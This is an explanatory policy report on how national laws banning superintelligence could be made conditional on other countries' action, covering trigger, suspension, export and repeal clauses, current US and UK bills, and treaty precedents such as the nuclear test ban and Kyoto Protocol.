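# Reciprocity clauses and conditional entry into force in national laws to halt superintelligence

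## What a conditional halt law is

A halt law is a national law that prohibits developing superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task) or pauses AI development above a stated level. The legal effect of a conditional halt law depends partly on what other countries do. The law may come into force only when they pass a similar law, stop applying if they break theirs, or restrict trade with countries that have none.

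In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A conditional halt law is one possible answer to that objection.

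### When a law starts and when it stops

Enactment is the passing and signing of a law, and commencement is when the law starts to have legal effect. In the United States, a federal law takes effect on enactment unless Congress provides otherwise. It then stays in force until a later law repeals, amends or supersedes it, as *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains. In New Zealand, an Act that does not specify when it commences comes into force on the day after Royal assent, according to the country's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee. In Britain, the UK Parliament explains, an Act may commence at once, after a set period, or only when a minister makes a commencement order.

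A law can take effect very long after it is enacted. Section 15 of Britain's Care Act 2014 provides for a lifetime cap on what people pay for social care, but the Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026) notes that no government has brought it into force. Newspapers could likewise call a halt law a ban when it had not taken effect and prohibited nothing.

A trigger clause deliberately uses this gap. With one, a law takes effect only once a stated event has happened, and in a conditional halt law that event is action by other countries. The technique is not unusual. Killion lists a start date that depends on foreign legislation alongside ordinary ones such as "60 days after the date of the enactment".

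A suspension clause stops a law already in force from applying if a stated event happens. The better-known sunset provision ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. For example, Congress had renewed one section of the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001, seven times by 2015. A repeal clause ends a domestic law once an international agreement replaces it. Sometimes the law's sponsors only promise to repeal it, and nothing in the text requires them to.

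An ordinary law stays in force until its opponents find the votes to repeal it, but a law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters find the votes to keep it. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, whom Killion cites, observed that a future Congress can end a law with a sunset by doing nothing. A suspension clause goes further by making the ban's survival depend partly on foreign governments.

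### How a treaty's start differs

A statute is a command from one state to the people and companies under its authority. A treaty is an agreement between states, which first consent to be bound and then become bound when the treaty enters into force. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main statement of the rules on treaties, defines a "contracting State" as one that has consented to be bound, whether or not the treaty is yet in force, and a "party" as one that has consented and for which the treaty is in force. States can therefore ratify a treaty over many years, and it begins to bind all of them together once enough have done so. For example, a conference adopted the Convention itself in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

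A trigger clause in a national law imitates this arrangement but lacks most of its legal mechanisms. Other countries have no rights under the statute and no legal grounds to complain if the legislature repeals it a month later. The Vienna Convention has an article on terminating or suspending a treaty after a breach, but a domestic ban still binds domestic laboratories whatever a rival country does, unless the ban's own text provides for a breach abroad.

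A treaty binds governments, but a government usually needs a domestic law before it can prosecute a company for what the treaty forbids. A country that wants a lasting halt will probably need both at some point, so the order in which they start and stop matters.

### Four forms, and the plain ban

Suppose that section 2 of an invented Act forbids anyone to develop superintelligence, and that a schedule at the back lists the countries whose conduct matters. The simplest way to make the ban conditional is a trigger clause:

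> "Section 2 takes effect on the day on which the President certifies to Congress that every country listed in Schedule 1 has an equivalent prohibition in force."

American legislators have drafted almost exactly this kind of law for nuclear weapons. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate in the House of Representatives, introduced the *Nuclear Disarmament and Economic Conversion Act of 2001* to carry out a 1992 District ballot initiative. The bill would have required the United States to dismantle all its nuclear weapons, but only once the President certified that every foreign nuclear power had "legal requirements comparable to those set forth in section 2" and that those requirements had taken effect. A bill in the 1993–94 Congress had contained the same clause. Norton was still introducing a revised version in 2025, but Congress has never passed one.

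Her 2001 text is also a risky model to copy because its trigger governs the whole Act, including a duty to "actively promote policies to induce all other countries to join". The duty to persuade the other nuclear powers would therefore have begun only when none of them still needed persuading. The *Nuclear Weapons Abolition and Conversion Act of 2025*, also a bill in the U.S. Congress, attaches the condition only to the transfer of nuclear weapons funding to other uses. A halt law can likewise make the ban conditional on other countries' actions but have the duty to negotiate with them start on the first day.

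The suspension clause reverses the sequence, so that the ban comes first and the test of other countries later:

> "Section 2 takes effect on enactment, and ceases to apply on 1 January 2029 if any country listed in Schedule 1 then has no equivalent prohibition in force, or on any later day on which the President certifies that such a country has abandoned its prohibition."

Domestic laboratories stop at once, but they may start again if the listed countries miss the deadline or if one of them later goes back on its own ban. The words "ceases to apply" do not settle whether the section then expires or becomes dormant. If it expires, as a law does at its sunset date, the legislature must pass it again, whereas a new certification could revive a dormant section without a vote.

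Another design leaves the ban alone and puts the condition on trade:

> "Section 2 takes effect on enactment, and from 1 January 2029 no person may export advanced AI chips to a country unless the Secretary of Commerce has certified that the country has an equivalent prohibition in force."

This ban stays in force whatever foreign governments do, and their conduct decides only how the halting country treats them. A US bill for a moratorium on new AI data centers contains a provision of this type. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, it would restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections. Such a provision works only for a country with something to withhold, and the United States has a good deal. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, policy researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt, notes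 that American companies design the vast majority of AI chips. It adds that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all of them, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for the finest etching. A country outside that supply chain could pass the same provision without putting pressure on anyone. It might do better with a ban on importing AI services from countries that have not halted, which the team also recommends.

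A repeal clause looks ahead to success:

> "This Act ceases to have effect on the day on which an international agreement prohibiting the development of superintelligence is in force for the United States and legislation to carry out that agreement has commenced."

The second half of the sentence is there because a treaty binds governments. Without that half, the domestic ban could lapse on the day the treaty entered into force and leave no law that binds the laboratories directly. The thinking behind the clause is common among campaigners. The *UK ASI Draft Bill*, by the British non-profit ControlAI, describes a domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement".

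To take effect, an unconditional ban needs only the words "Section 2 takes effect on enactment". The ban is unconditional in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the summary mentions no condition on the ban that depends on other countries.

The designs have different effects when no other country acts. Under the trigger clause, domestic laboratories never stop. Under the suspension clause, they stop until the deadline and then resume. The ban with export controls keeps them stopped and also cuts off chip sales to the rest of the world. A law with a repeal clause has the same effect as the plain ban, because there is no treaty to end it. If every listed country does act, all the designs produce a halt. The trigger clause therefore suits a legislator who would support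 a ban only if rivals halt too. The suspension clause meets that condition only after the deadline, and the repeal clause does not meet it.

### The fear of halting alone

The fear is that if one country stops and its rival carries on, the country that stopped will lose its lead, and the world may get superintelligence anyway from a less careful developer.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the same institute, estimate that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. These estimates are rough, and they come from people arguing for a global agreement,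 whose case is stronger if the lead is short. They also cover only the time a follower would need to reach the present frontier. It is harder to estimate how fast the follower would move beyond that point with nobody ahead to learn from, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far the frontier is from superintelligence. Still, the concern would remain if the lead were somewhat longer or shorter. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also thinks a halt by the leading country alone is most likely insufficient, because the country in second place will catch up and continue.

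Two fears are mixed together here, and they call for different clauses. One is the fear of losing a contest. President Trump put it bluntly at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. For someone with this fear, a suspension clause offers real protection because American laboratories can resume work if China breaks its ban.

The other fear is that superintelligence will be a catastrophe whoever builds it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team holds this view and argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. People with this fear see no gain in their own country rejoining the race, since a second dangerous project does not make the first one safer. To them, a suspension clause is useful only as a threat to keep other countries compliant, and carrying it out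 would be a disaster. They have more reason to prefer export controls, or a ban that lasts until a treaty replaces it. Much of the disagreement over conditional halt laws comes from people having different fears, though those debating the laws seldom separate the two.

### The fear that everyone waits

A condition meant to keep a country from having to halt alone can also prevent any country from halting, because each government can pass a law and then wait for the others to act.

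Careless drafting can keep conditional halt laws from ever taking effect, even when the governments sincerely want a halt. Suppose the United States and China both adopt Norton's wording, so that each law takes effect only when the other country's requirements "have taken effect". Each law would wait for the other, and neither ban would start. Treaties avoid this deadlock because consent and entry into force are separate steps. A trigger clause can avoid it in a similar way by counting a foreign law as soon as it is enacted, provided that nothing holds that law back except an equivalent condition. The two laws would then start together.

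Reluctance remains even with better wording, however. Scher and colleagues describe developers who fear catastrophe but race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each does what is sensible alone and all end up worse off. The reluctance may also spread. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies in countries inclined to join a halt to lobby against it once they have to compete with companies in countries that stayed out. A suspension clause has a similar problem, since a rival knows from its deadline exactly how long it must hold out before the ban ends.

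A condition may still be the right choice. If a legislature will never pass a plain ban, a conditional one may be the strongest law it will accept, and a trigger that two or three governments have enacted at least gives diplomats something to work with. It is unknown how many of the people who object to their country halting alone would vote for a conditional law, and how many would find another objection.

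### What the drafter has to settle

The choices come in a natural order, because each depends on the one before.

1. Whose action counts? A clause can name countries or describe a class. Norton's bills refer to all countries possessing nuclear weapons, so any new nuclear state would acquire a veto over American disarmament merely by building a bomb.

2. What must those countries have done? The condition may concern their laws or their conduct. Norton's 2001 bill asked for comparable legal requirements, while a later version, according to the Congressional Record (2023), required that nuclear-armed countries "have begun the verifiable and irreversible elimination" of their weapons. If the test concerns laws, the drafter also needs an equivalence test, a standard for deciding whether a foreign law matches the domestic one closely enough.

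3. Who certifies it? Certification is an official's formal finding that a condition has or has not been met. A president who dislikes the ban can defeat a trigger clause by never making the finding, so the drafter may want a deadline for the decision or a different official.

4. What follows a breach? The ban might end, pause or continue while penalties fall on the country at fault, and the text should provide for the weeks in which nobody is yet sure that a breach has occurred.

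5. Can the legislature simply repeal the law? In the United States it can, as with any ordinary statute, and so even a plain ban carries an unwritten condition: if rivals race ahead, Congress may vote to end it. A suspension clause turns that possibility into a rule announced in advance, and an official's finding can then do what would otherwise take a majority in both houses and the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

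## What current AI bills and draft agreements say about other countries

Legislators have so far used almost none of these designs for AI. Two bills in the US Congress and one in the UK Parliament would halt some part of AI development, regardless of what other countries do. As of early October 2026, no legislator in any country seems to have introduced a bill whose ban takes effect only if another country adopts one too. The only formal condition on foreign conduct in the three bills is a restriction on exports, and copying it into a halt law would not make the halt reciprocal.

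Sanders introduced the oldest of these measures, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 25 March. He and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The second act's pause on advanced AI would begin at once, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

The British bill began as a draft by ControlAI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons in September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described the American and British efforts together that same month. The text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* dates from May, so its wording and clause numbers may differ from those in the version Sobel introduced and are worth checking before reuse.

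| | What stops | When it stops | What ends the halt | Where other countries come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data center bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers | On enactment | Later US laws with set safeguards, one of which must expressly end the moratorium | No AI hardware exports to countries without "comparable" laws |
| US superintelligence bill | Superintelligence for good; other advanced AI for a time | The pause starts at once | For the pause, a new federal department with staff and rules; for the ban, nothing | US policy to seek agreements and use export controls |
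| UK draft | Superintelligence, and some research leading to it | Three months after Royal Assent | Nothing | A minister must seek a treaty |

The data center bill combines an unconditional halt with a condition on trade. The other two are plain bans, and their sponsors hope treaties will follow. ControlAI's draft has no suspension or repeal clause, and the sponsors of the American superintelligence ban mention neither in their accounts of it.

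### The export condition in the data center bill

The data center bill restricts buildings, not AI models, so it is not strictly a halt law. Laboratories could keep training new systems in their existing data centers but could not upgrade those centers. The moratorium covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or very high-power racks.

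The moratorium lasts until Congress passes further laws that meet the requirements in section 3(b)(1). Those laws must ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, that policies prevent job losses from AI, and that the American people share in the wealth of AI companies. They must also ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, that local communities can refuse them, and that the data centers create union jobs without government subsidy.

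Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce, from the day of enactment, to prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws in effect that are "comparable to the laws described in section 3(b)(1)". The prohibition extends to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country, so it would still apply after a chip's first sale.

The problem is that the cross-reference is to section 3(b)(1), which lists the safeguards, while the moratorium itself is in the words before that list. A country that copied only the American moratorium would therefore fail the test and lose access to American chips. If a country instead adopted the safeguards and kept building data centers, it would pass, and could import American hardware for new ones while American companies were unable to build any. The United States would also fail its own test at first, since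 the moratorium exists because Congress has not yet enacted those safeguards.

This makes some sense given Sanders's aim. The bill's official title describes a moratorium that lasts "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public", so the halt is a way to get regulation, and the export rule presses other countries to regulate too. But a drafter who wants other countries to halt has to point the cross-reference to the prohibition.

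Other features of section 4 would cause difficulty even with the right cross-reference:

- The bill does not define "comparable". American officials have had to apply the word before, for example to foreign rules that protect sea turtles from shrimp nets, but here they would have to compare whole programs of labor, energy and product safety law. One of the listed aims is to share wealth with "the people of the United States", and it is unclear what the foreign counterpart would be.

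- Other countries get no time to comply. Probably none of them has all the listed laws, so on the first day the export ban would fall on nearly everyone, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, on which the chip supply itself depends. A government that was willing to pass a comparable law would lose its supply before it could.

- Nobody has to certify anything. The Secretary must prohibit exports to countries that fail, but the bill sets no date for a decision and no procedure for a country to claim that it has passed. A Secretary who opposed the policy could be generous about what counts as comparable, or slow to issue the prohibition.

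The export ban in Section 4 also has no expiry provision. The later law that lifts the moratorium need not repeal the ban, so the United States could start building again and still refuse hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. Foreign governments would then have reason to see the ban as ordinary trade protection, and would be harder to persuade that its original purpose was shared restraint.

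### The British draft and its duty to negotiate

ControlAI's draft would make it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Under clause 40, the whole Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, without a commencement order.

But much of the Act would have little effect on that day. The draft has separate controls on "precursors", things that bring superintelligence closer, such as an AI system's ability to break into computer networks on its own and research that AI systems carry out on AI. The Home Secretary must specify these in regulations and prescribe the precautions that developers have to take. The draft sets no deadline for the regulations, although it gives the Home Secretary six months to set up a scheme for whistleblowers. Until the regulations exist, the separate offence of automating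 AI research would have no content, and prosecutors could not use the rule that a material improvement in a precursor skill creates a presumption of substantial risk.

A Home Secretary who wanted to wait and see what the US and China did could therefore delay much of the Act, even without a trigger clause. ControlAI probably didn't intend this, since it wants the ban regardless of what other countries do. The draft could prevent such a delay by including the first list of precursors in the Act itself, or by setting the same six-month deadline for the regulations.

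Part 5 of the draft contains the international provisions. Clause 32 requires the minister to "seek to secure" an agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide prohibition. This is a duty to try, so a government that negotiated and failed would not have broken it. The agreement should provide for inspection and enforcement, let further states join later, and allow its parties to adopt measures "to induce the accession of non-parties". The draft does not specify those measures, but they could include the trade restrictions that the MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends.

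Clause 33 is easier to enforce politically, because Parliament could see whether the minister had complied. It requires at least one international meeting at ministerial level in each half of the year. An annual report to Parliament must cover the meetings held and the steps the government took toward a treaty, and the first report must also set out the government's negotiating objectives. Such duties keep a minister working on a subject after attention has moved elsewhere, though a government can fulfil them all without wanting an agreement.

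The draft's duty to negotiate a worldwide treaty has two weaknesses. It falls on the "Secretary of State", which in the draft means the Home Secretary, whose department handles policing and immigration, rather than on the Foreign Office. The draft also names only the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as ones the minister must engage with, and leaves others to the minister's discretion. Britain could therefore satisfy the clause without speaking to China, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues centers on a coalition led by the United States and China. If a British ban is mainly a means of getting those two countries to agree, the clause should name both.

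The draft puts no pressure on countries that continue the work it bans. It does not prohibit buying AI services from them, and it contains no export ban, though a British export ban would have little force. Under clause 38 a person commits an offence only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so a British company could lawfully move its training runs, computers and staff to a country without a ban.

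Clause 34 of the British draft requires plans for the case where activity "within or outside the United Kingdom" appears likely to produce superintelligence. The plans must cover the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police, and officials must test them at least every six months. The draft therefore treats a foreign project as an emergency for Britain to prepare for, not as a reason for Britain to resume its own, so it does nothing to reassure a legislator who mainly fears falling behind.

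### The American ban on superintelligence

The bill by Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI systems, which Stan reports are those trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies that build advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

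The end of the pause therefore depends on the US government alone, but the condition is still open to manipulation. A president who disliked the pause would have a reason to fill the department quickly and approve light rules, and one who liked it could leave posts empty. The phrase "fully staffed", if it appears in the final text, would also invite lawsuits, because a large department nearly always has vacancies.

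The bill says only that the policy toward other countries is to seek agreements and use export controls. Roll Call reports that the AI department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements. A foreign government could not tell from this what it must do to keep its supply of chips. The export rule in the data center bill is poorly suited to a halt, but it does at least state a test. A vague policy does have the advantage of leaving American negotiators free to decide what they will accept.

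The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two definitions of superintelligence, and the difference would matter in comparing laws. Their one-page summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their release on the day of introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The first definition could include a system that is only as good as people at many things, while the second would not. Both also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

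ControlAI's definition covers any system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to neutralise, get around or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It does not mention general intelligence. Suppose the United States and Britain had both passed their bills, and a third country's law took effect when both "prohibit superintelligence". The official responsible would probably certify that this condition was met. Yet a system that beat people at most intellectual tasks but could not threaten the British state might be illegal in the United States and still legal in Britain.

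Opponents mainly fear halting alone while China continues. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said the bill would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks" (ITIF, 2026). The Associated Press also counts this fear among the central arguments against sweeping restrictions (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times).

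Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan understood he had to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty, and that "we can do that again now". This is a good argument for talking to China but a weak one for his bill as written, because Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy their missiles together, and neither did so first in the hope that the other would follow. Supporters of the bill could say, perhaps rightly, that stopping a dangerous project at home is worth doing anyway, or that China will not take American proposals seriously while American laboratories are racing.

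### Offers that depend on what others do

Two chief executives of AI companies have come closer to supporting a conditional halt than the legislators have. The findings at the front of the U.S. Senate bill, which explain the reasons for the law and are not binding, cite statements both men made in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies also paused. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Sanders uses these statements to support a moratorium that would bind American companies whether or not anyone else stopped, which neither man had offered to support.

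Hassabis's and Amodei's offers differ in ways that matter for drafting a law. Hassabis spoke of a pause by countries and companies, and of knowing about it, so an official applying his condition would have to check what foreign companies were doing, not just read foreign statutes. Amodei spoke of slowing down, which is hard to certify without a numerical measure, such as a limit on the computing power used in training. Neither condition, as described in the findings, names the countries that matter. If Hassabis meant every country, any government with a large enough data center could block the pause.

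Two public statements also set conditions of another sort. The March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, in a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The other statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. That condition applies only to the end of the ban, and it depends on scientists and the public. A halt law could use it to decide when the ban ends and a condition about other countries to decide when it starts.

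On 23 September, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who head two leading AI companies, told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted no part in international regulation of AI.

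Companies have also written conditions into their own safety policies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes promises from Meta to "stop development" and from OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not make their systems safe, and a similar promise that Anthropic made in 2023. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises.

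The quotations omit the conditions under which the companies can loosen their commitments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a system of high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

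Both policies work like private suspension clauses, and OpenAI's has a feature worth copying in a halt law. If a competitor behaves badly, OpenAI may relax its own requirements by a step but must keep them above the competitor's level. Similarly, if a listed country broke its ban, a halt law might let domestic laboratories resume some research under inspection while the prohibition on superintelligence stayed in force.

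OpenAI's version is weak because OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor has behaved badly enough, and it gains by deciding that one has. A statute would at least give the decision to an official. Anthropic's version has a deeper problem as a model for legislation, because a competitor can trigger it just by catching up, without doing anything wrong. A national ban that applied only while the country was well ahead would lapse when the race became close, which is when people who fear a race most want restraint.

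### What the bills' prospects depend on

None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. In Britain, backbenchers' bills seldom pass without the government's help. The Associated Press considers the superintelligence ban unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the ban's sponsors want it to be a top priority if Democrats win back both houses in the November midterm elections.

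Even if Democrats won both houses, Trump could veto the bill, and he told the UN that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Democrats would need two-thirds of each house to override him, which no plausible result in November would give them. Unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds, the earliest realistic date for an American halt law is after his term ends in January 2029. A different president would therefore probably apply any clause drafted now, and its schedule might list a different set of leading AI countries.

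Milder bills have more bipartisan support, including two described by Scripps News. The AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, also bipartisan, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Neither would halt development, but amending a bill like the FRONTIER Act to include a conditional halt might be easier than passing a separate law.

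There may also be people who would accept a ban only if it were conditional. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their bill. He has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Neither has said he would back a ban that waited for China, so this is only a guess.

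Talks between the US and China have moved a little. Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Axios then reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), that the US government had announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. On 8 October, IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026) quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio on a new task force under Jay Clayton, which will consider possible regulation and ways to increase AI's benefits. Rubio described AI as a challenge that requires governments to cooperate, a softer position than the president took at the UN.

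A dialogue about incidents falls far short of a halt. It could still help future drafters if the two governments used it to work out which laws and limits each would accept from the other, because a trigger clause could then refer to specific terms. Nothing reported so far suggests that they have started doing this.

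## Choosing which countries must act, and what counts as acting

Even if the United States and China agreed on limits, a drafter would still have to decide which countries' laws the clause refers to and what those countries must have done. The clause can name the countries, require action by a certain number, or require action by countries that together hold a set share of some total, such as the world's AI computing power. This choice largely determines which countries can delay a halt.

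### Naming the states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it is still not in force. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996).

The governments that insisted on a list cared about eight countries in particular. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the Acronym Institute's history of the negotiations, explains that Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt wanted every state able to test a nuclear weapon to join before the treaty took effect. Diplomats took this to mean the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Naming only those eight would have caused offense, so the negotiators looked for a neutral criterion that would include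 them.

Britain proposed a list of the countries that hosted important stations in the treaty's monitoring network, and India responded by withdrawing its stations. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, then found a list that India could not leave. It consisted of participating members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that also appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear reactors. India still refused to accept the treaty.

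The criterion covered 36 countries besides the eight. One was Bangladesh, which complained that as one of the world's poorest nations it would have to decide on ratification by "budgetary arithmetic", though it did eventually ratify. Egypt and Iran, which have no nuclear weapons, still have not ratified, so each can block a ban on tests it has never carried out. But the broad criterion also covered North Korea, which was not among the eight and has since tested several bombs.

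The nuclear test ban treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Worldwide, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified (Gungor, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, 2026).

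Russia took less than a month to revoke its ratification of the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. On 5 October 2023 President Putin asked the Russian parliament to revoke it to "mirror" the position of the United States, according to European Pravda's *Putin Signs Law Revoking Russia’s Ratification of Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023). He signed the law on 2 November. The United Nations' depositary notice *Russian Federation* (2023) gives 3 November as the date of the withdrawal and includes Russia's statement that it remains a signatory. The Arms Control Association's *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that Russia also promised to keep its monitoring stations running.

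If the treaty had been in force, a state that wanted to leave would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A dormant halt law would be as easy to abandon as a treaty that is not in force, because it would not yet restrict any laboratory and the government could cite other countries' inaction as its excuse. The longer a clause goes unmet, the more likely early adopters are to drop out.

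The list is also very hard to correct. Annex 2 is part of the treaty, and states can propose amendments only "after the entry into force". They therefore cannot use the amendment procedure to remove Egypt until every country on the list, including Egypt, has ratified. A legislature can amend a statute at any time, but it may be slow to do so. A halt law could let an official remove a country from the schedule but leave additions to the legislature, because each addition gives another country a veto.

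Most of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system has been built while the treaty waits to enter into force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a Russian explainer on the treaty, puts the planned system at 337 facilities, of which more than 90 percent are operating. A halt law could similarly require companies to register large clusters of AI chips from the day of enactment, so that inspectors would know where to look if the ban ever took effect.

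If a halt must cover the United States and China, the obvious choice is to name both. Each then has a veto, which is what legislators who fear halting alone want. If Britain and the United Arab Emirates were also named, a lost vote in the House of Commons or Abu Dhabi's demands for concessions could stop a halt that both leading countries had accepted. The treatment of India suggests that the wording also needs care. An American law that names only China looks like a demand, while matching laws that each list both countries look more like an exchange.

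Published drafts of an AI treaty offer little help here. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft by Scher and colleagues presents it as an agreement between the United States and China that others later join, and none of the fifteen articles it covers contains a condition for entry into force. An agreement with two founding parties hardly needs one, because it can start when both accept it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is multilateral, so it does need a rule for which countries must accept it before it takes effect. But its closing articles, where treaties usually put such a rule, deal with amendment and withdrawal.

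### Asking for a number of states

Many of the countries negotiating the test-ban treaty, including India and Australia, preferred to require a set number of ratifications from any states. The Chemical Weapons Convention used such a rule, requiring 65 ratifications. It entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties.

If a law takes effect once a set number of countries have acted, no single country can block it, but the number may be reached without the countries that matter. Iran suggested that the test-ban treaty should enter into force once 65 of 68 listed states had joined, and some delegates pointed out that the missing three could well be states with nuclear weapons. An American halt law that took effect when "any five countries" had banned superintelligence would have the same flaw. Five countries without advanced AI laboratories could bring it into force, and American companies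 would have to stop while Chinese ones continued.

In the test-ban talks, the United States favored requiring 40 ratifications, including those of all five declared nuclear powers. A similar combination of named countries and a minimum number would suit a halt law fairly well. An American clause could require action by China and any two countries from a list that included Britain, the UAE, France and Japan. China would keep its veto, and Britain and the UAE would still have a reason to act, but neither of those two could prevent a halt by itself.

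### Asking for a share of a total

Under Article 25, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent of those emissions and Russia for 17.4 percent.

At first neither the United States nor Russia could block the treaty alone. The other countries had 63.9 percent without the United States and 82.6 percent without Russia. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia joined, because the remaining countries had only 46.5 percent.

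Russia benefited from this position. Later in 2001, other governments agreed to nearly double the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004, the European Union settled terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it entered into force in February 2005 without the largest emitter.

A country can block a share threshold if the combined share of the other countries willing to join is below it. A drafter should check whether the threshold could still be met if the largest holder refused. The 2015 Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties and 55 percent of the world's emissions to take effect. It did so within a year, helped by the United States and China joining on the same day.

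For AI, suppose, using invented figures, that the United States has 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15, the UAE 5, Britain 2 and everyone else 8. The United States would meet a 55 percent threshold by itself. To make China indispensable, the threshold has to be above 85 percent, the combined share of all the other countries. At 86 percent, the United States and China together would fall one point short, and either Britain or the UAE could make up the difference.

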